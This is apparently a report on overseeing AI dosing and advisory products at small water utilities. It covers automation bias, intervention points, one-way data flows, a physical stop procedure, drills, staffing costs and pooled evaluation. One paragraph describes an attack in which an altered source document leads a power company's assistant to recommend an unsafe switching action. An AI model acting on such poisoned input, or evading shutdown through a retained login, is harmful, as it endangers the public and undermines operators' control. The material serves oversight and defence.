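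Twelve seconds matters little when chlorine takes an hour to react. Workload and fatigue matter more for a person on call at night. Participants were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each one-point rise in their own workload on a ten-point scale, and 1.40 times less likely for each one-point rise in fatigue. These figures are uncertain, since this study did not reproduce several findings from the same team's earlier one.

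The utility's three employees could not approve every dose, even if their attention never lapsed. The add-on sets a dose every hour, or 8,760 a year. If each employee works 1,800 hours a year, having someone on duty to approve them all would take nearly five people.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

A rule that someone must approve each dose may fail to catch errors. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such rules can also make a faulty system seem acceptable. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automation, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input, though none of those seven defined it precisely.

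Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. Police officers in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in the United States often overrode algorithms, but usually made outcomes worse by doing so. On this argument, the policies create a false sense of security. Officials adopt tools they might otherwise have rejected, and when something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the person who approved the decision.

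At the example utility, the vendor might answer every concern about the add-on by saying that staff make the final decision. If a bad dose got through at two in the morning, the person on call would be responsible for a decision that nobody could expect them to check. A vendor could make the same use of CISA's statement that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, or of the EU's requirement that some operators assign oversight to competent people.

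Green proposes that agencies justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this before the agency could use the algorithm. A small utility could do a modest version of this by showing its town council the results of its tests, including how often staff caught wrong doses.

Green's evidence comes mainly from courts, policing and welfare, where a wrong decision may not become apparent for years, if ever. A chlorine test takes a few minutes and does not depend on the AI. Green also cites some contrary evidence, a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The argument is convincing against using human approval to justify buying a doubtful product, but weaker against having staff test the water, because they then have evidence of their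 own.

### When people do catch errors

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. At the example plant, an employee would need to be able to change the dose, have a way to know whether it is wrong, be alert enough to act, and want to find errors. Someone woken at two in the morning with only the AI's recommendation on a phone can change the dose and may want to find errors, but has no way to know whether the dose is wrong and is not alert enough to act.

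Experience helps people resist wrong AI advice, although studies disagree about how much. It reduced the effect of wrong suggestions on the radiologists but did not remove it. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infection diagnoses, clinicians with at least 11 years of experience resisted wrong advice much better than medical students. On a scale where values above 1 mean that the AI misled people, the students scored 1.4 and these clinicians 0.9. When the most senior employee at the example plant retires, the utility may lose its best check on the AI.

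Staff also need checks that are easy to do and suited to the likely fault. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised an AI coding agent. They missed hidden defects but felt confident, because they ran generic checks instead of tests that would have exposed a particular fault. If the integrator rewrites a pump program with an AI coding tool, watching the pump start normally is a generic check. A more specific test would simulate a low tank and a fault signal together to see whether the pump stays off when it should.

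A utility can measure whether its staff still check the AI's recommendations. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes counting how often people correct planted errors. The example utility could do this on paper, so that no wrong dose reaches the pumps. Once or twice a year, one employee takes ten past cases with the AI's doses, makes two of the doses wrong and asks a colleague to review all ten. If the colleague approves both wrong doses, the plant should not count on that person's approval as a safeguard.

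### Choosing when to call a person

Instead of approving every dose, staff can decide in advance which situations need a human decision. CISA suggests basing these intervention points on safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the state of the plant. The example utility might choose the start of a storm, a disagreement between the two chlorine meters and the first dose after an update. Staff might then get 20 calls a year instead of having to approve 8,760 doses. If nobody answers a call within 15 minutes, the PLC switches to the fixed dose of 2.0 to keep the plant safe.

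The call should give the readings but not the AI's recommended dose. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on the 122 questions on which an AI was least confident. The AI got 46 right and 76 wrong. Seeing the AI's two best answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could have been chance, and people who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answer more often than not. The employee should therefore choose a dose from the readings and the dosing table before looking at the AI's.

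Sharma and Pursiainen describe four ways to combine people and AI, and expect operators to use several at once. The AI may act alone within set constraints, act while a person supervises, wait for a person's approval, or work within goals and limits that people set beforehand. The example plant could have staff supervise the add-on during weekdays, require a person's decision at each intervention point, and rely on the PLC's limits at night.

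Language models need a stricter rule, which is that operators should not use them for safety decisions, meaning those that could lead to physical harm. CISA warns against this mainly because the models can invent plausible but false information and staff may act on it. An assistant could explain what a low-chlorine alarm means, but it should not decide whether the alarm can wait until morning. The rule still seems right for a plant with nobody watching at night. Models have improved greatly since CISA issued the guidance in December 2025, but even the best models in the Google study described earlier did not answer close variants of easy questions consistently.

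Thapa and colleagues describe one way human approval could fail. An attacker alters a document that a power company's assistant uses as a source, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. A worker under time pressure and tired of alarms accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure.

### One-way data flows

Many AI products need data from the plant, but few need permanent inbound access. Besides having the plant push data out, as described earlier, CISA recommends one-way transfers and a holding area where the operator can log the data that leaves.

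For the alum adviser, the plant's computer could send hourly averages to the vendor's servers. Staff would read the recommended dose on a separate office computer and type it into the SCADA system. A fault or an intruder at the vendor could then produce a bad recommendation but could not change a setting directly. The utility can keep using the one-way feed that the integrator set up for shadow mode.

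This does not work for an AI that controls a pump from the cloud, because the dose setting has to come back to the plant. The chlorine add-on should therefore run on a computer at the plant and send out copies of its readings if the vendor needs them. The vendor then cannot log in to fix a problem, and someone at the plant has to install each update. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a utility that updates a few times a year.

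### Stopping the AI

Closing an AI program may not stop what it has already started. Suppose the add-on sends the PLC a schedule of 24 hourly doses at midnight. If a worker closes the add-on at 4 a.m., the PLC may still carry out the remaining 20. An AI agent in the office could also have emails, purchase orders or work orders waiting to go out. Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* makes this point in its title.

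The example utility could keep these instructions on a printed card next to the control screen:

1. Turn the switch on the pump's control panel from "AI" to "conventional", and check that the dose changes to 2.0.
2. Delete any scheduled doses and any other tasks the AI has waiting.
3. Disable the AI's account and the vendor's remote access.
4. Copy the logs before anyone restarts or reinstalls anything.
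5. Test the water by hand, then again an hour later.
6. Call the vendor and the integrator.

The switch comes first because it protects the water even if the other steps take all night. It should be a physical switch wired to the PLC, because a button on the SCADA screen won't work if the screen freezes.

Disabling the account matters because a program with a valid login can reconnect. Changing the password may not be enough, since some systems keep an existing session open or accept a separate digital key. Staff should ask the vendor for a list of every account and key the product uses. The AI also needs its own account, because staff cannot block a login they share with it without locking themselves out. At the example utility, the integrator administers the computers, so the staff need their own administrator password, perhaps kept in a sealed envelope at the plant.

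### Practising without the AI

Staff can take over only if they still know how to run the plant by hand. CISA recommends written procedures for interventions and incidents, but staff also need to practise them.

The monthly day without the alum adviser, suggested earlier as a way to stay independent of the vendor, can also serve as a chlorine drill. The three employees take turns, so each practises four times a year. The person on duty follows the stop card, works out both doses from the printed table and tests the results. A colleague records how long it takes to reach a steady, correct dose. Some drills should happen during storms, and at least one a year should start with a phone call at night. Staff can also practise with the SCADA screen off and set each pump at its own control panel.

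Drills expose practical problems, such as expired test chemicals or an out-of-date dosing table. During a drill, a second person should be present and the automatic limits should stay on, so that a beginner's mistake does not reach customers.

### A minimum routine

The routine below covers the alum adviser and the chlorine add-on together. Some of the work would be necessary without AI.

| When | Task | Hours a year | Needed without AI? |
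|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, 10 minutes | Test chlorine by hand and compare with both meters | 61 | Yes |
| Daily, 5 minutes | Update the running sum; read the overnight alarms and rejected doses | 30 | No |
| Weekly, 30 minutes | Run a jar test | 26 | Yes |
| Weekly, 30 minutes | Compare the jar test with the adviser; rerun five reference cases; read vendor notices | 26 | No |
| After each update, 2 hours | Rerun the full reference set (assuming four updates) | 8 | No |
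| Monthly, 2 hours | Run the plant without AI | 24 | No |
| Yearly, 4 hours | Test every hard limit with the integrator | 4 | No |
| Yearly, 2 hours for each employee | Practise the full stop procedure and review cases with planted errors | 6 | No |
| Yearly, 4 hours | Check the formula and alarm thresholds against the year's records | 4 | No |
| Yearly, 4 hours | Review accounts, remote connections and backups | 4 | Yes |
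| **Total** | | **193** | **91 hours yes, 102 hours no** |

The plant stops sending water to the town during the yearly test of the hard limits. The integrator requests a dose of 5.0, then requests a sudden drop, and then disconnects the add-on. Staff also run a sample with no chlorine through the analyser. Each time, the PLC should respond correctly and someone's phone should ring.

The 102 hours that the AI adds would cost $4,080 in staff time, plus $600 for the integrator. Under the earlier assumptions, the two products together save at most $7,750 a year after subscriptions. Oversight would therefore use up about 60% of those savings and take about two thirds of the 150 hours that the alum adviser saves. A larger plant could spread much of the same work over a bigger chemical bill. A small operator should include these hours when deciding whether to buy, because a vendor's estimate of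 savings probably leaves them out.

The routine leaves several risks uncovered. It does not show whether the "pump health" alarm would catch a real fault, so staff still need to inspect the pumps. An update that makes the alum adviser worse only in unusual storms could pass the reference set and go unnoticed until one occurs. Hand tests for chlorine do not measure by-products, which need laboratory tests. The routine also does not detect an intruder on the plant's network. Water Online's *Who's Watching The PLCs?* addresses that problem for utilities without a full-time security team, but the monitoring it calls for would take extra time.

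The routine also requires all three employees. If one leaves and the post stays empty for six months, the other two have to cover the night shifts as well as the checks, and the checks are easier to skip.

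## Sharing oversight among small operators

If several hundred utilities use the same alum adviser, each has to read the same notices, retest the same updates and work out how the model responds to a faulty reading. One group could do that work for all of them, and would probably do it better than three people who also have to run a water plant, though some jobs still have to be done at each plant.

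### Which jobs to share

| Job | Done once for everyone | Done at each plant |
|---|---|---|
| Examining the product | Test it on many rivers and question the vendor | Test it on this river's storms and with this plant's meters |
| Negotiating terms | Agree one contract with an off switch and notice of updates | Check that the contract covers what the vendor installed |
| Watching for updates | Run a large reference set after each release and report what changed | Check the version number and rerun a few local cases |
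| Collecting incident reports | Look for patterns across plants and warn the others | Report bad doses, with the readings and version |
| Limits, sensors, staff and fallback | Publish templates | Set the limits, clean the meters and practise without the AI |

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, divides the work similarly in *SAFERai.power*, its project to build shared methods for assessing AI. The vendor's evidence covers the product's version, purpose, limits and test results, while the utility's covers its own use of the product, including permissions, training and monitoring. EPRI keeps the two separate because a utility can deploy a suitable product unsafely.

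### What pooling saves

Suppose specialists spend 1,200 hours evaluating the alum adviser. They collect past cases from 40 rivers, test the adviser on a simulated plant, review the vendor's records and write up the results. At $200 an hour, this costs $240,000. If 300 utilities split the bill equally, each pays $800 for four hours of work. (All these figures are illustrative.) Each utility also needs its own site check, which would take about 45 hours of staff time if it resembled the test of the chlorine add-on.

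| Utilities sharing | Evaluation hours each | Site check hours | Total hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 45 | 1,245 |
| 10 | 120 | 45 | 165 |
| 30 | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| 300 | 4 | 45 | 49 |
| 3,000 | 0.4 | 45 | 45.4 |

A group of 30 utilities already avoids 97% of the evaluation hours that each would need alone, while growing from 300 to 3,000 members saves each one less than four hours. A state association might therefore be large enough, although 30 members would still have to pay $8,000 each. Beyond a few hundred members, nearly all the remaining work is the site check. The evaluators could shorten this check by supplying ready-made sensor faults and a spreadsheet, but the utility would still have to do it.

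In practice no small utility would spend 1,200 hours on its own evaluation, so pooling would give it an evaluation it would otherwise never have, rather than save it that time.

Pooling also gives operators more cases of rare events. One plant's pump fails too rarely to show whether its "pump health" alarm works, but 300 pumps that each fail once in five years would produce about 60 failures a year. If the alarm caught 54 of those, the utilities would know that it catches about 80% to 95% of failures, provided the pumps are similar and the plants also report the failures it missed. Storm data are harder to pool because one weather system can hit 50 plants at once, and an adviser that does well on 299 rivers may still fail on the 300th.

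### Shared help with AI

Trade associations and research bodies mostly offer written advice on AI. NRECA, the electric co-ops' association, published a sample AI policy in 2024 and updated it in 2026. According to NRECA, the new version covers assessment before deployment, a matrix of risk tiers, AI agents and outside vendors. A co-op places each system in a tier, which determines how much training, assessment and oversight the system might require. The policy also includes sample language for reviewing vendors' products, and NRECA encourages co-ops to work out their legal requirements with an attorney. NRECA makes the policy available to its voting members (*AI Is Accelerating System and Data Risks for Co-ops*). It could save a co-op weeks of drafting, but the co-op still has to do the assessments it requires.

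Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) helps electric utilities choose what to use AI for, with a catalogue that ranks uses by how serious a failure would be and how mature the technology is. The Center for Internet Security's *AI Playbooks for SLTT Cybersecurity Leaders* does something similar for state and local bodies, and includes a playbook on vendors and procurement. In WaterISAC's June 2026 advice for the water sector, Snow suggested starting with an inventory that includes AI features in vendors' products, and recommended the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI framework as probably the easiest to begin with. A utility that followed this advice would be better organised, but it would still not know whether its dosing adviser works.

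EPRI's project comes closest to pooled evaluation, but its full toolkit is not due until 2028. The project is meant to produce a standard file of evidence for each AI system, test protocols, pilot evaluations and an open-source assessment tool. Small utilities pay $15,000 a year for two years and contribute about 80 hours of skilled staff time. The annual fee is nearly twice the $7,750 a year that the example utility saves with its two AI products combined. The fee makes sense for a mid-sized co-op that wants to influence the method, but a very small one would do better to wait for the free toolkit.

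Utilities have no agreed place to report an AI that gives bad advice when no attacker is involved. At the 2024 workshop on AI in critical infrastructure, Crichton and colleagues found well-established channels for reporting cybersecurity problems but no equivalent for AI. Participants widely agreed that sharing AI failures would help, but disagreed about whether reporting should be formal and required or informal. The workshop report proposed using the existing information-sharing centres for AI security, and possibly creating a central body to analyse AI safety and security across sectors. If the example utility's adviser recommended too little alum in a storm, the staff could tell the vendor but would have no obvious way to warn other plants.

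### Advisers, volunteers and state programmes

Small utilities usually need hands-on help more than documents. Information-sharing centres send out alerts but typically do not offer such help, according to Axios' *CISA cuts risk exposing small businesses to cyber threats*. Rural water associations have travelling advisers, known as circuit riders, and the National Rural Water Association has a cybersecurity version of the programme. It works with DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer project that the DEF CON hacker conference runs with the University of Chicago. The project matches volunteers to utilities by skill and availability, according to Harris School of Public Policy's *First water utilities take volunteer cyber help*.

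The associations mainly contribute trust, since utilities are wary of letting strangers near their controls and the volunteers may not understand how a water plant works. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported that the volunteers had partnered with only five utilities by August 2025. A year later, the project had nearly 450 volunteers and had paired many of them with utilities in seven states, according to SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026).

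The two organisations launched the Water Watch Center in August 2026, shortly after the attacks on Minnesota's water systems. DEF CON Franklin uses grants to pay five security companies to monitor the networks of utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people, at no charge to the utilities. When a company's software detects a possible attack, the company alerts the utility, which can fix the problem itself or ask for a volunteer. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reported that more than 100 systems had contacted the centre by late November. That is about 0.2% of the roughly 45,000 community systems of that size, and some of those that made contact may not be receiving the service.

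This monitoring is designed to find intruders, so bad advice from a dosing adviser would not set it off. It may also miss an intruder who interacts directly with a PLC, because monitoring designed for office networks does not always cover control equipment. Vanderbilt University researchers on the project are building digital twins, which are simulated copies of water systems, to test automated defences. Their work may eventually be more useful for overseeing AI, because a twin of a small treatment plant might also provide the realistic simulation that the example utility could not afford.

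States also offer some help. Maryland's cybersecurity programme is helping the centre enrol rural utilities. In Texas, Project Watershed 250 offers free vulnerability assessments and simulated attacks, and is supposed to expand nationally, according to a security executive quoted in Alger's *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (2026). New York gives wastewater operators four hours of credit towards licence renewal for completing the Cyber Readiness Institute's course. AI training could count towards renewal in the same way, and would take no extra hours because operators already have to earn the credits.

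There is little evidence on how well these arrangements work. The most informative evaluation so far is a pilot by the Cyber Readiness Institute, in which 43 of 72 utilities finished a free course. The pilot trained 551 employees and contractors. Over 90% of the 57 people who answered the feedback survey said they understood the basics better, but the survey measured their satisfaction and not whether their utilities became more secure. The institute learned more about recruitment. It phoned more than 1,100 utilities, and only a handful of them started the course. Over half of the utilities that associations recruited finished, compared with a third of the others. Utilities that listen to their association may already be better organised, so the associations' involvement may not explain the whole difference.

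Small operators may not use a service even when it is free. TechRadar's *A free service to protect US critical infrastructure against Russian cyber attacks* reports that three security companies closed a scheme offering vulnerable sectors four months of free protection because too few organisations used it. Jake Braun, a co-founder of DEF CON Franklin, described a water utility with two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade. Braun told Cybersecurity Dive that such a utility has nobody to act on alerts or assessments. A pooled AI evaluation would meet the same problem if it arrived as an 80-page report. That utility would find a short instruction much more useful, such as "Do not use version 4.2 when turbidity is above 50".

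### The shrinking of federal help

The US government has cut back much of the help that small operators got from CISA. This included federal money for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which the non-profit Center for Internet Security runs for state and local governments. For more than 20 years, MS-ISAC had shared threat intelligence and provided monitoring free or at a heavy discount, according to Center for Internet Security's *CISA says its not abandoning the states. Cyber officials aren’t so sure* (2025). CISA let its agreement with the organisation end on 30 September 2025. It called this a new model that would strengthen accountability and "maximize impact", and pointed governments to its own grants, free scanning and regional advisers.

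By then CISA had far fewer people to do that work. It had lost roughly 1,000 staff by June 2025, according to *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* (Geller, 2025). *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that the administration asked Congress to cut $495 million from the agency's budget and that Congress agreed to around $300 million. The proposed 2027 budget would cut it further.

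On 25 August 2026 a CISA official told the agency's field staff to stop performing six free assessments, and the news became public in early September. For each assessment, a regional adviser met the operator, asked questions and used CISA's software to produce a report with recommendations. Five dealt with topics such as ransomware and incident response. The sixth, the External Dependencies Management Assessment, covered how an organisation manages the risks of relying on suppliers. It was probably the closest federal service to oversight of vendor AI. It assessed the operator's own practices, so it would not have shown whether a dosing adviser works, but it might have prompted the example utility to ask who supplies the model and what happens if that company withdraws it.

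CISA told Cybersecurity Dive that it was retiring "legacy questionnaire assessments" to reduce redundancy. It now directs operators to its Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a set of recommended practices with their own questionnaire, which it says have the same objectives and will produce better national data. Jeff Greene, who used to run the agency's cybersecurity division, disagreed. He thought the two belong together because the old assessments measured an organisation's current state and the goals help it decide what to work on. Older versions of the software can still run all six assessments, but the example utility's staff would have to interpret the results themselves.

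It is unclear how much small operators have lost. The executive quoted by Alger pointed out that no public data show how many operators used the assessments or what difference they made, and doubted that CISA's regional staff could ever have reached all the small water utilities. Geller (2026) reports in *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts* that five House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to study the effects of the cuts. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* that CISA has also begun hiring again and that its October strategy sets out a yearlong review of its capabilities.

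Some federal help is still available. In August 2026, CISA was still offering free scans for internet-exposed equipment. CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Shared Services Program* (2025) provides commercial security services to selected water, energy and health organisations, but it depends on Congress renewing its funding each year. EPA has announced $30 million in grants for training and technical assistance to small water systems, according to Water Online's *EPA Announces $30 Million To Support Small Water Systems*. The grants are for water quality, but an adviser who helps a plant improve its jar tests also helps it check its AI.

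### Weaknesses of a pool

Pooled evaluation has a funding problem because utilities that pay nothing can still read the published results. Extra readers don't raise the cost, but if only 100 of the 300 utilities pay, each one's share rises from $800 to $2,400, and some of the paying utilities may then drop out too. EPRI gives paying members early access and a say in the design, which will probably appeal more to large utilities than to small ones. An association could instead pay for evaluations from its ordinary dues, although members without AI might object. Public money would avoid the problem. Congress already funds help for rural water systems through a contract with the National Rural Water Association, and Braun argues that Congress could increase the amount.

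Vendors are the obvious alternative source of money, but they have an interest in the results. EPRI charges AI platform companies $40,000 a year to take part, though it says higher fees bring no commercial advantage or extra influence. Microsoft, which sells AI, paid for both the Cyber Readiness Institute's pilot and the 2024 workshop. Neither is obviously biased as a result, but neither had to decide whether a sponsor's product was safe. An evaluator that takes vendors' money should at least keep them from choosing the testers, seeing the test cases in advance or blocking publication. A group of 300 utilities could easily refuse the money, since a vendor that paid half the cost would save each of them only $400. Refusing would be much harder for a group of ten, whose members would each have to pay $24,000.

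Evaluations also go out of date. If the vendor releases four updates a year and each takes the evaluators 100 hours to retest, the extra work comes to 80 minutes a year for each of the 300 utilities. That is manageable, provided each report names the exact version tested and utilities treat the report as expired once their own version differs. EPRI plans to define which changes should trigger a new assessment. Sharing evaluations works less well if the vendor retrains the adviser for each river, because there would be 300 versions and the evaluators would have tested only a few. They could still check how the vendor retrains and tests the model, while each plant reran its own reference set.

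A more serious worry is that every member could rely on the same mistaken result. Suppose a shared evaluation has a 90% chance of finding a particular fault and one utility's own test has a 40% chance. If 300 utilities test separately without sharing results, about 180 of them will put the faulty adviser into service. If they all rely on the shared evaluation alone, the average falls to 30, but there is a 90% chance that none of them will use the faulty adviser and a 10% chance that all 300 will. Hundreds of towns could then have cloudy water in the same storm season and compete for the same engineers and laboratories.

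Utilities can reduce this risk by continuing to test at their own sites and reporting what they find. If only 5% of the plants noticed the fault in daily use, those 15 could warn the other 285. The group could also have 20 members use a new product through one storm season before the rest adopt it. Each plant should still set its own hard limits, which protect it even if every evaluator missed the fault.

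Liability is the least settled of these problems. If an association announces that the adviser has "passed" and a town later issues a boil-water notice, the town may blame the association, and the vendor may argue that independent experts found nothing wrong. The vendor could also sue over an unfavourable report, as Newag sued its critics. The evaluators can protect themselves to some extent by publishing measured results for a named version instead of a verdict, and by getting the vendor's written consent to publication before they start. The decision and most of the responsibility would stay with the utility, which would at least have some evidence to base its decision on.

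Plants that report incidents take a legal risk too. Axios reported in October 2025 that legal protections for companies that share threat data with the federal government had just lapsed, and that small utilities with no lawyers were left to work out how to share it. Those protections concerned cyber threats, so a plant that reported its own bad dose might have had little protection even before they lapsed. An association could collect such reports under an agreement that keeps the plant's name confidential.

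### Voluntary pools or a mandatory body

All of the shared help described so far is voluntary, so it mainly reaches utilities that are willing and able to ask for it. The main proposal for a mandatory body in the water sector is H.R. 2594, the AWWA-supported bill to create a Water Risk and Resilience Organization. According to LegisTrack's *To establish a Water Risk and Resilience Organization*, EPA would certify the organisation, which would have exclusive authority to propose and implement cybersecurity rules for systems serving 3,300 or more people. This threshold is almost the same as the one for the existing risk assessments, so the rules would again cover the example utility but not Braham.

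The organisation does not exist. The bill's sponsors introduced it in April 2025, and in August 2026 PolicySoup's *H.R. 2594 (119th)* still listed it in committee, with no hearings or amendments. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again. They have done so before. LegiPlex's *US Congress House Bill HB2594* lists an earlier version, H.R. 7922.

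A mandatory body could solve the free-rider problem if it had the power to charge every utility it covers. It would also have more influence over vendors, since a product that failed its requirements would lose thousands of customers at once. But the bill is about cybersecurity, so the organisation might never examine whether an AI gives good advice.

Binding rules may also suit AI badly for another reason. Crichton and colleagues describe a "compliance culture" in infrastructure, in which an organisation either meets a requirement or does not, but an AI model is right only some of the time, and how often depends on the conditions. If a mandatory body approved the dosing adviser, many utilities might stop checking its recommendations against their jar tests, which would make any fault the body missed much more dangerous. A voluntary evaluation carries some of this risk too, but a busy manager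 is more likely to question an association's report than an official approval.

Voluntary pools seem the better place to start for evaluating products. They need only a few dozen members, and they can use contracts that other public bodies have already negotiated or share an audit, as some European banks do. The case for compulsion is stronger for incident reports, because the plants that don't report voluntarily may be the ones with the most to report. But legislators would achieve more by requiring vendors to report than by requiring utilities with three employees to do so, because vendors hear from all their customers.

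The example utility can begin before anyone sets up a formal pool. It can ask the vendor for the names of three other plants that use the adviser, preferably on muddy rivers, and exchange version numbers, failed test cases and bad doses with them by email. If the adviser goes wrong at two of the four plants in the same week, the vendor will find it harder to attribute the errors to conditions in one plant's river.
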